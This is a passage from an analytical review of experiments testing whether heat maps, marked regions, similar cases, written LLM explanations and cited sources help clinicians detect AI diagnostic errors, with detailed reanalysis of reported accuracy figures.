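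The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reproduces one of the biased model's heat maps. The researchers had trained this model to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. The patient did not have pneumonia, and the map highlights bones outside the lungs, because bone density changes with age. The map was therefore at least roughly faithful to the model, and it should have looked implausible to anyone searching for an infected lung, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

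Unaided, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far the AI moved that figure, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who did not (the table's figures are rounded). The 95% interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have made the loss of accuracy a quarter worse or recovered almost two thirds of it, but not all of it. The maps also added 1.5 points when the model was sound, so there is no clear sign that they helped clinicians notice the bias.

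The average may also understate the harm. The Hospitalist reports that accuracy was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments, and each patient required three assessments. If the bias affected only one of the three diseases and accuracy on the other two stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the affected disease would have fallen by about 34 points.

Jabbour points out that a clinician has to understand what an explanation shows before she can use it to find a fault. That is difficult with a chest X-ray because the ribs lie over the lungs, so heat on a rib can look like heat on the lung behind it. Few of these participants would have had a radiologist's training. The software also showed a heat map only when the model's score for a disease was above 50. The maps could therefore help participants question a false detection, but not notice a disease the model had missed.

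### Marked regions and similar cases

A box around a suspicious area is easier to read than a heat map. *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested boxes against similar cases. They recruited 220 physicians: 132 radiologists and 88 who worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician opened eight chest X-rays and then received advice from a simulated AI, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw a box around the region that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar.

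| Advice | Accuracy with marked region | Accuracy with similar case |
|---|---|---|
| Right (six cases) | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong (two cases) | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| All eight, weighted | 75.5% | 70.5% |

Physicians with boxes scored five points higher on average, and all of that gain came from cases where the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, they did slightly worse than physicians without boxes, but the difference was well within chance. Their overall score was about the same as the 75% they would have scored by copying all the advice. Taken at face value, these figures imply that boxes would raise the average score for any system that is right more than a quarter of the time.

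Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when it came with a box than when it came with similar cases, whether the advice was right or wrong. Prinster and colleagues call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. The physicians did not seem to notice the effect, as their ratings of the advice's usefulness and of their own confidence showed no clear difference between the two formats. A hospital that surveyed its staff would probably have missed it.

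Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison images, including those that supported the wrong diagnoses. There was no AI model, so neither kind of explanation could have exposed a faulty one. The radiologists drew tighter boxes and chose comparison images more typical of the disease when the confidence attributed to the AI was high. That confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, so a wrong diagnosis was as likely as a right one to come with a tight box and a high score. The experiment therefore measures how physicians respond to competent-looking evidence that is unrelated to whether the advice is right. Explanations from a real system might look worse when the system is wrong, although Chapagai and colleagues found little sign of this in heat maps.

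The similar-case group saw a single image, always of the disease the AI had suggested. Filtering cases this way hides evidence against the diagnosis, so the result is weak evidence about a system that shows the most similar archived patients regardless of their disease.

The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without an explanation. It shows that boxes did better than similar cases when the advice was right, but not whether either is better than no explanation. That comparison matters because a prediction alone can make a large difference. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten sonographers estimated how far a pregnancy had progressed, with help from a model that explains its estimates by comparison with typical images. The model's predictions alone cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days.

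*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) included advice without an explanation, but all of the advice was correct. In the experiment, 117 internal and emergency physicians and 106 radiologists reviewed eight chest X-rays, half of which had arrows pointing to the area that supported the diagnosis. The analysis covered six of the eight cases. The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the internal and emergency physicians. The radiologists' gain of 3.4 points was not statistically significant, perhaps because they were already right in most cases.

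The advice was always right, so the researchers counted an answer as accurate whenever the physician agreed with it. The result would therefore be the same whether the arrows helped physicians see the disease or made the advice more persuasive. If the arrows raised agreement with wrong advice by the same amount, they would lower accuracy on those cases by 5.7 points.

Gaube and colleagues say they wanted to test an ideal system, and that one or two errors in eight cases might have led participants to dismiss it as incompetent. They also expect these physicians would have followed wrong advice. When correct advice came without arrows, physicians agreed with it about as often as in the team's 2021 experiment, in which many participants also accepted wrong advice.

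### Naming the dermatologist's criteria

A mark on an image shows where to look but not what the system found there. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that also names the finding. It looks for characteristics that dermatologists use, such as grey patterns or white lines, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two that are typical of the disease. The clinician sees the name of each characteristic and an outline of the area, taken from a Grad-CAM map. The design is a concept bottleneck with a simple rule, so the named characteristics determine the diagnosis, although the system can misidentify them.

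In the study, 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, classified the same images three times, at least two weeks apart. They worked unaided in the first round, saw the system's diagnoses in the second and also saw the explanations in the third. The system was right 81% of the time. Balanced accuracy in the table is the average of accuracy on melanomas and accuracy on harmless moles.

| Measure | Diagnosis alone | Diagnosis with explanation |
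|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system, all images | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the system when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The system's diagnoses alone raised clinicians' accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations raised it by less than one more percentage point, which was not a significant difference. Clinicians agreed with the system significantly more often when it gave explanations. Their agreement with its errors rose by 4.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9, so this increase could be due to chance.

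There were only two possible diagnoses, so when the system was wrong, clinicians were right only if they disagreed with it. Their accuracy on these cases fell from 37.0% to 32.1%. The overall figures imply that agreement with the system's correct diagnoses rose by only about two points, from roughly 80% to 82%. The explanations did not make clinicians more selective about when to agree, and may have made them less so.

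Confidence and trust changed much more than accuracy. Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12% and their trust in the system's diagnoses by 18%. Both rounds used the same diagnoses, so better advice cannot explain the additional trust. Trust also did not depend on how certain the system was, even though the explanations distinguished strong evidence from weaker evidence. Clinicians rated their trust at 6.95 out of 10 on average when the system was certain and 6.96 when it was not.

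When clinicians and the system both diagnosed melanoma, the clinicians tended to trust it more if it named the same characteristics they had chosen in the first round, though the correlation was modest (0.23). This tendency would help them catch errors only if the system's explanations differed from their own more often when its diagnosis was wrong.

A second study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), did find a gain in accuracy. In it, 76 dermatologists classified 16 images with a newer version of the system while the researchers tracked their eye movements. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

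Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons the result differs from the earlier one. The new system was more accurate (86.5%), it showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them, and participants no longer had to rate their confidence and trust. But in both studies every participant saw the explanations last, on images they had already classified. The researchers cite evidence that physicians remember medical images poorly, which makes it less likely that participants recalled particular moles. Participants could still have become better at the task or more familiar with the system, and an effect as small as 2.8 points could partly reflect that.

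The eye-tracking data suggest that dermatologists looked harder at an image when they disagreed with the system. In the first round, with the diagnosis alone, their eyes came to rest on 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. In the second round, with explanations, the figures were 22.7 and 16.7. The researchers found no significant difference between the rounds in cases where the system's diagnosis was wrong, so the data don't show that explanations prompted closer inspection of its mistakes.

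### Right advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice, and some recent studies suggest that this is the larger problem. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, asked 125 participants to look for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head scans. Each participant read every scan in three separate sessions, once without AI, once with the AI's prediction, and once with the prediction and an annotated image. The cases appeared in random order in each session.

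*The Lancet Digital Health* has since published the study. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 50 of the participants were radiologists and 75 were other physicians or trainees, and that the AI's advice was correct in 80% of cases. Ignoring correct advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice did. Annotations made participants less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

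When the AI was right, annotated advice multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.84 compared with no AI. That would raise a reader's accuracy from 70% to 81%, for example. The figure combines the effects of the prediction and the annotation, because unaided readers had neither.

*Calibrating Reliance* (2026) reports a similar pattern among more than 300 medical professionals in six settings, including knee scans and heart tracings. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by two percentage points, and ignoring it was more common and more consequential than relying on it too much.

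These findings are compatible with readers being poor at detecting the AI's errors. Suppose a reader sees 50 scans with advice that is right 80% of the time. She has 40 chances to ignore right advice and 10 to follow wrong advice. If she ignores 15% of the right advice, she makes six errors, and if she follows half of the wrong advice, she makes five. Ignoring right advice then causes more errors than following wrong advice, even though she misses half of the AI's mistakes. The six errors matter most to a hospital that wants the highest average accuracy, but a hospital that relies on her to catch the AI's mistakes needs to know about the other five. Annotations that make her accept advice more readily could add to those five.

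### Why the results differ

Expertise seems to have opposite effects in two of these studies. Among physicians reading X-rays with arrows, the non-specialists gained most. In the first melanoma study, the clinicians most involved in dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained most from explanations, while those who rarely practised it lost accuracy. This makes sense because the X-ray advice was all correct, so the physicians who knew least gained most by agreeing with it. Some of the melanoma advice was wrong, and clinicians needed enough knowledge to judge whether the named feature was really there. The second melanoma study found no link with experience, but it measured years in dermatology instead of involvement in dermoscopy.

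Specialists may also have little room to improve. The systematic review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added to the prediction. The improvement from adding the heat map was not significant.

The share of wrong advice ranged from none in the arrow study to a quarter in the comparison of boxes and similar cases, and in the respiratory failure trial half of the AI's predictions came from a biased model. Clinicians' vigilance probably depends on how many errors they meet. Physicians rated right advice from the AI at 5.28 out of 7 in the arrow study, and the same kind of advice at 4.96 in the 2021 experiment, where a quarter of the advice was wrong. Ratings of advice from a human radiologist hardly differed between the two studies. A system in routine use may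 be wrong less often than in most of these experiments, so clinicians may resist its mistakes less often on a ward than they do in an experiment.

The experiments also have the least data on wrong advice. In the comparison of boxes and similar cases, each group made only about 220 diagnoses with wrong advice. A study would need about 1,250 such diagnoses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 25% to 30%, even if every diagnosis were independent. Because these studies are so small, finding no significant effect is weak evidence that explanations do not affect error detection.

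A clinician's ability to check the finding herself may matter more than any of this. If a box marks a supposed lung edge on the emergency physician's X-ray, and she knows what a lung edge looks like, she can see in seconds that nothing is there. The clinicians in the respiratory failure trial could not check the diagnosis by looking at one spot, because it also depended on the history and laboratory results. A clinician who realised that the model was relying on bones would have known to ignore its score, but she would still have had to make the diagnosis using her own judgement, which was right 73% of the time.

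HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which the AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but worse when images contained atypical features or unrelated artefacts. The clinicians performed best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

In the respiratory failure trial, highlighting the bones prevented few wrong diagnoses, if any, even though the bones were easy to see. Clinicians may therefore also miss the error when an AI mistakes a chest drain for evidence of a pneumothorax, although they are well placed to catch it because a drain is easy to see.

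## Experiments with written explanations

A written explanation can tell the emergency physician what to look for on the X-ray as well as where, but a language model can describe a lung edge just as fluently when there is none. The text will help her catch errors only if she checks it against the image.

### Right and wrong advice, good and poor explanations

Kayser and colleagues tested their text generator, trained on radiologists' reports, on 85 medical students and doctors. All had some training in reading chest X-rays, but none was yet a specialist radiologist. Each person read 80 X-rays, all with the AI's diagnosis: 20 had nothing else, 20 also had a heat map, 20 a written explanation and 20 both. Participants judged whether the finding named by the AI was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The researchers told them that each set came from a different AI model, but one classifier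 made all the diagnoses and was right 70% of the time in every set.

Three specialist radiologists had already judged whether each diagnosis was right, though their agreement was only moderate. They also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. If the diagnosis was wrong, they rated how correctly the explanation pointed out findings that would be relevant to that diagnosis. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis could therefore score well, for example by pointing out a hazy patch that really was on the X-ray but could have been caused by infection, fluid or bleeding.

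Splitting the explanations into a better-rated and a worse-rated half gives four combinations.

| Combination | Diagnosis | Explanation | Example | Effect compared with the diagnosis alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Poor | Collapsed lung tissue | The poor explanation helped participants spot the error |
| Confusing | Right | Poor | Aspiration (food or fluid inhaled into the lungs) | Participants were less accurate |
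| Misleading | Wrong | Good | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the lung's air sacs) | More participants agreed with the error |
| Convincing | Right | Good | Pneumonia | Accuracy was high, especially with text |

The misleading combination shows that a correct explanation can do harm. A participant who checks the explanation against the image will find it true, and may then accept a diagnosis that the explanation does not establish.

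Participants' average accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, their accuracy was 7.3 percentage points lower with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points lower than with a heat map alone. When the wrong diagnosis came with a better-rated explanation, text made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with it than no explanation did.

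When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was poor, accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with heat maps and 5.7 points higher than with both together. Participants probably paid less attention to the quality of text than to the quality of heat maps, which would explain both the gains and the losses. Poor text made them doubt the AI less often than poor heat maps did, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

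The advice was wrong in only 30% of the cases, so a loss of 7.3 points on those cases and a gain of about 3 points on the rest left the average almost unchanged.

The combination of text and heat map worked best when correct diagnoses had good explanations and wrong diagnoses had poor ones. The accuracies below come from the paper's statistical model.

| Shown with the diagnosis | Accuracy when explanation quality matched the diagnosis |
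|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.3% |
| Text | 76.5% |
| Heat map | 79.1% |
| Text and heat map | 83.6% |

The advantage of the combination remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although some of the study's other effects did not. Kayser and colleagues suggest that participants combined information from the two sources. If the text on the emergency physician's screen described a lung edge and the heat map highlighted the chest drain, she could see that they disagreed. With only one of them, she would have had no such warning.

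When the quality of the explanation did not match the diagnosis, accuracy fell by 4.9 points with heat maps and by 3.9 points with both (p = 0.06). The value of the combination therefore depends on how often a system's wrong diagnoses come with bad explanations. In this study, wrong diagnoses tended to have worse explanations. But the researchers picked 80 cases out of 160 partly to get an even spread of ratings, so the study cannot show how often this would happen in routine use.

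Participants preferred text alone, the format with which they were worst at catching errors. When they ranked the four supposed models, text alone had the best average rank (1.85), followed by text with a heat map (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and heat maps (3.11). They also judged the model with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. They spent 42.8 seconds on each case with text and 36.0 seconds without an explanation, but did not take more time when the explanation contained errors, so they may have spent the extra seconds reading the text rather than checking it.

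### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, each with a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the others saw advice from a version of GPT-4 from early 2024 in one of three formats.

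| Advice | Radiologists | AI's own accuracy | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

Step-by-step explanations also beat short answers by 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) and lists by 9.7 points. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians "identify and correct potential errors" in the AI's diagnoses.

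That experiment mainly compares a short justification with a long one. The short answers averaged 63 words, and the printed example cites the findings that support its diagnosis, although the paper describes this format as a diagnosis without explanation. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words. The paper calls them chains of thought, but the printed example gives the diagnosis before the reasons.

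The longer explanations did not clearly help radiologists catch errors. Radiologists who saw them followed wrong diagnoses in 30.4% of cases. With short answers, radiologists followed wrong diagnoses in 30.6% of cases when the AI's explanation was also wrong and in 25.0% when the explanation was correct.

The published percentages allow a closer check, because with groups of 24 and 23 they fit only one set of counts.

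| | Short answer | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the AI was right | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Right diagnoses that radiologists followed | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | 28.3% | 30.4% |
| Correct diagnoses gained by following the AI, as a share of all diagnoses | 66.7% | 73.9% |

The two groups differ by 7.2 points in the last row, which accounts for the whole advantage of step-by-step explanations. Radiologists could otherwise reach a correct diagnosis only by overruling the AI when it was wrong, so the two groups must have done that about equally often per 100 cases. Roughly 4.5 of the 7.2 points come from the AI being right in one more case, which could easily be due to chance. The rest come from radiologists following correct AI diagnoses more often.

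The radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations rejected about 70% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, but more than half the time they replaced the wrong diagnosis with another wrong one. Spitzer and colleagues note that the AI alone, which was right in 80% of cases, did better than every group of radiologists, so this group must have scored below 80%. Cases where they followed a right AI diagnosis account for 73.9 points of their score, which leaves at most about 6 points from the 20% of cases where the AI was wrong. They therefore gave the right diagnosis in no more than about 30% of those cases.

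The paper tests in two ways whether the AI's differing accuracy explains the result. One analysis adjusts for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right in each case. After this adjustment, step-by-step explanations still multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 1.65 compared with short answers, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 87%, for example. More accurate advice may therefore not fully explain the gain. But the analysis pools right and wrong advice, so it cannot show that radiologists caught more errors.

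The other analysis keeps only the cases in which the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. Step-by-step explanations had no significant effect in these cases. Accuracy was 94.0% with them, 89.6% with short answers, 95.8% with lists and 77.6% without AI. These percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and because accuracy was so high, the AI was almost certainly right in all of them. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this restriction removes cases in which AI advice made a larger difference. It also removes the wrong advice needed to test their claim about errors.

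Differences between the groups could also have contributed, because each radiologist saw only one format and the groups were small. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics, the advantage over short answers was significant only at the 10% level.

Radiologists' responses to wrong advice differed most clearly when the advice was a ranked list of diagnoses. They followed the first diagnosis on the list 80.0% of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong, and 63.3% of the time when only the diagnosis was wrong. This is surprising because a list of alternatives seems like a safeguard against settling on one diagnosis too early.

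One reason, Spitzer and colleagues suggest, is that five named options can look like a complete set, so clinicians stop considering anything else. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in 4 of the 20 cases. In the paper's sample case, a 59-year-old woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and other masses in her liver. The right diagnosis was melanoma of the eye, but the list began with "metastatic carcinoma" and did not include melanoma.

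The step-by-step answer for the same patient correctly identified melanoma but gave "pathological confirmation" as one of its reasons. The case description says only that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis, and gives no pathology result. Mistakes like this hardly affected whether radiologists followed a correct diagnosis. They did so 90.8% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was not.

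### Skin images and readers with different training

Xu and colleagues compared the same four kinds of AI support in two groups with very different training. (HospiMedica's report that clinicians did best without an explanation was about this study.) In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the other, 153 primary care physicians looked at images of various skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Each person saw 12 images, with only one kind of support. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images for the public and about 79% of the images for the physicians.

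The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points. For physicians it counts only the first diagnosis on their list.

| Shown with the AI's prediction | Public, AI right | Public, AI wrong | Public, all images | Physicians, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 | +25.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 | +21.6 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 | +21.0 |
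| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 | +17.7 |

Among the public, the formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The public were right 69.7% of the time without AI. Assuming that figure was the same for images the AI got right and images it got wrong, adding text to the prediction raised the adoption rate from about 28% to 44% and lowered the resistance rate from about 79% to 70%. Text would give higher average accuracy than the prediction alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

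The evidence for this trade-off is moderate. Compared with the prediction alone, text explanations did not significantly increase the gain from right advice or the loss from wrong advice when each was considered separately, but the gap between their effects with right and wrong advice was significantly larger (p = 0.032).

The instructions for writing the explanations may have made them unusually persuasive. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4V write each explanation from the classifier's label, and told it to list only criteria it was certain of and add nothing else. Explanations for the public also had to follow the ABCDE rule, a checklist of melanoma signs that these participants had just learned in the study's tutorial. The participants therefore read an explanation in familiar terms even when the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions may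 have encouraged a confident tone.

*Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026 as *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people*. The detailed figures here come from the 2025 preprint, whose main results appear to be the same. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department at Columbia University (DBMI), gives the public's gain and loss with text as about 13% and about 21%. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that physicians did best with the prediction alone and gained least from text, but the 8.1-point difference between the two was not statistically significant in the preprint.

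### Did the physicians resist wrong advice?

Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation came with it, so Xu and colleagues describe them as resilient. But their accuracy had little room to fall. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. They had a photograph but no medical history and could not examine the patient, so these figures do not measure how well they would do in a clinic.

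Accuracy measures resistance to wrong advice only among people whose first diagnosis was right. A physician who first typed "eczema" for a case of Lyme disease, then switched to the AI's wrong diagnosis of "psoriasis", has followed bad advice, but the analysis records no effect because her accuracy is zero both times.

About half of the physicians answered before seeing the AI's advice, and each saw wrong advice on two or three images. This gives about 190 answers that wrong advice might have changed. If 11.5% of these were right at first, wrong advice could have changed only about 22 right answers to wrong ones, or five or six for each kind of explanation. The experiment could hardly have detected whether physicians resisted wrong advice better with one kind of explanation than with another.

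The physicians also often failed to follow correct advice. With AI, their first diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, but it would have been right about 79% of the time if they had copied the AI's diagnosis. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they made its diagnosis their first choice only about 30% of the time. Many added it lower on their list, since the share with the right diagnosis anywhere among their three rose by 43.5 percentage points. This looks more like general caution about the AI than an ability to tell its right diagnoses from its wrong ones.

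One sentence in the preprint's supplement seems to contradict the main text, because it describes the physicians' performance as dropping when the AI gave wrong advice. The sentence is based on a figure of −34.9 points, which is the effect of wrong advice minus the effect of right advice. The figure is negative because right advice raised accuracy a great deal while wrong advice left it almost unchanged, so it does not show that accuracy fell.

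Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did. The researchers classed participants as deferential if they never gave a right answer when the AI was wrong. The deferential share was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, and 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease.

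This measure also doesn't separate diagnostic skill from resistance to the AI's advice. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting every one of those two or three images wrong, and would then count as deferring to the AI. A more knowledgeable physician would be less likely to get them all wrong, even if she treated the AI the same way.

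The preprint's results are less regular than Columbia DBMI suggests in stating that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with participants who had one to three years of medical experience, the deferential share was 16.4 percentage points lower among those with 10 to 20 years, but only 3.1 points lower among those with more than 20 years. The 3.1-point figure is very uncertain because few participants had that much experience.

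Zewe reports that lead author Orson Xu explains the physicians' resilience by saying that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against her training. That may be true in ordinary practice, but in this experiment the physicians' own diagnoses were wrong almost nine times out of ten. A physician who kept her diagnosis was therefore resisting the AI, but usually not catching an error.

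The results for physicians' confidence are more promising. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. Among the public, text weakened this correlation when the AI was wrong. If physicians became less confident when they were likely to be wrong, a hospital could send those cases for a second opinion. But the reported p-value of 0.010 fits a correlation across only about 26 data points, so the correlation probably compares physicians with each other. That would help a hospital identify which physicians need a second opinion, but not which patients do.

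### Seeing the AI's answer first

The same experiments also varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Half made a diagnosis before seeing the advice. The other half saw the advice together with the image, answered, and then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders, either among the public (p = 0.650) or among the physicians (p = 0.572).

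Xu and colleagues found more deferential participants among those who saw the advice first. Among the public, the share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, which was not statistically significant. The largest difference among physicians was 19.0 points, for those who read text. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance. But each of the eight combinations of explanation and order had only about 19 of the 153 physicians, so 19 points is a difference of about four people, which chance could easily produce. The measure of deference also has the problems already described.

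The idea is still plausible. Gaube and colleagues had suggested that a diagnosis seen at the start acts as an anchor, whether it comes from a person or a machine. Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to conflict with this, in which suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming their own hypotheses but helped little afterwards. These could both be true if early advice is more influential whether it is right or wrong. It would then raise average accuracy when it is usually right, but its errors would be harder to catch.

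Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Clinicians who then cling to their own answers may miss some correct diagnoses, but the hospital would get an independent opinion on each patient and a record from which to calculate adoption and resistance rates.

### What could reconcile the results

The results disagree partly because the tasks differed. In the X-ray experiment and the melanoma task, participants only had to accept or reject one answer, so anyone who rejected a wrong diagnosis was right, and extra trust in the AI's errors directly lowered accuracy. The radiologists and primary care physicians had to supply their own diagnosis. They could reject the AI's error and still be wrong, or follow it when they would have been wrong anyway. Their apparent resilience to AI errors therefore does not contradict the overreliance found in the other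 two experiments.

The readers also differed in what they could check. The radiologists had 13.6 years of medical experience on average, and they could confirm many of the reasons in the explanations by rereading the written case description, which mentioned facts such as the masses in the liver. The students and doctors in the X-ray experiment had to find a faint sign on an image, and members of the public, after a short lesson, had to judge whether a border was irregular. The emergency physician is somewhere in between, since she can verify that a doctor has already treated her patient for a pneumothorax more easily than she can verify a lung edge.

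These differences may explain why text misled some readers more than others, but no group clearly caught more of the AI's errors with text alone than with a diagnosis or short answer. The public caught fewer, the radiologists caught about the same number, and the primary care physicians started with too few right answers for the experiment to detect a drop. Text improved results mainly because readers accepted more of the AI's right diagnoses. The best evidence that explanations can help readers catch errors comes from text shown with a heat map, and it applies only when the explanation of a wrong diagnosis is visibly poor.

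The physicians' data could provide a better test without a new experiment. Xu and colleagues recorded the diagnoses that physicians typed before and after seeing the AI's advice. For each kind of explanation, researchers could count how often physicians replaced their own diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. This would measure overreliance even among physicians whose first diagnosis was wrong.

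## Interfaces that give the clinician evidence to check

An explanation can persuade a clinician without helping her check whether the diagnosis is right. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that this is why explanations rarely improve decisions. In their view, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem alone would take.

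Fok and Weld's main example is a maze, where the task is to say whether a route leads from the entrance to the exit. If the AI only answers "yes", a person has to believe it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. How the AI found the route makes no difference to her, so Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability for a single decision.

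The saving is easy to calculate. Suppose the AI is right in a share a of cases, a check takes time v and always settles the matter, and a reader who finds an error then solves the problem alone in time s. On average,

time per case = v + (1 − a) × s

This is less than s whenever v is less than a × s. If the AI is right 80% of the time and an unaided diagnosis takes 60 seconds, checking saves time as long as it takes less than 48 seconds. A 10-second check would bring the average down to 22 seconds. Accuracy rises as well:

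final accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h

where h is the reader's own accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that is right only 10% of the time working with a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they reach 82%, because she recognises the AI's few right answers and ignores the rest. With the figures for MAI-DxO and physicians with reference materials on the hardest cases (83% and 36%), a perfect check would give 89% if their errors were independent.

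The AI's reading of the emergency physician's X-ray is harder to check than a route through a maze. If a drawn route crosses a wall, another route may still work. Similarly, if she finds no lung edge where the AI described one, she knows the AI's reason is false, but the lung may still be partly collapsed, and she has to make the diagnosis unaided.

Diagnosis also usually means choosing the best of several candidates. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits and ask which is nearest. They expect that seeing a route to one exit would hardly help, because another exit might have a shorter route. Seeing the shortest route to each exit would make the answer easy to check. A list of findings that fit a pneumothorax has the same weakness as the single route, since some of them may fit a skin fold equally well.

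Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 decision tasks from published experiments. They judged that explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five tasks, one involving mazes and four involving question answering. In all five, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same improvement occurred in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three the AI's answer and confidence score were enough to produce it without an explanation. The table is a weak test of the argument because Fok and Weld classified the explanations when the results were already public, and because the one clearly medical task, sepsis treatment, is among the 21 that showed no such improvement.

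### Cited sources in a test with physicians

A retrieval-augmented model looks up documents and answers with links to them. The cited passage could make a medical answer easier to check, as a drawn route does for a maze, because reading one paragraph is quicker than searching the literature. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with CORA (Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant), which answers questions about skin disease. Chanda also led the two melanoma studies.

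For each question, one language model searches clinical guidelines and a textbook for up to three rounds, stopping once it judges the passages sufficient. A second model, Llama-4 Scout, receives the ten most relevant passages, chooses an answer and lists the passages it used. This list is self-reported, so a listed passage may not have influenced the answer.

The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first unaided. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, marked whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. It improved for 37 physicians, stayed the same for eight and fell for one. The published counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying its answers.

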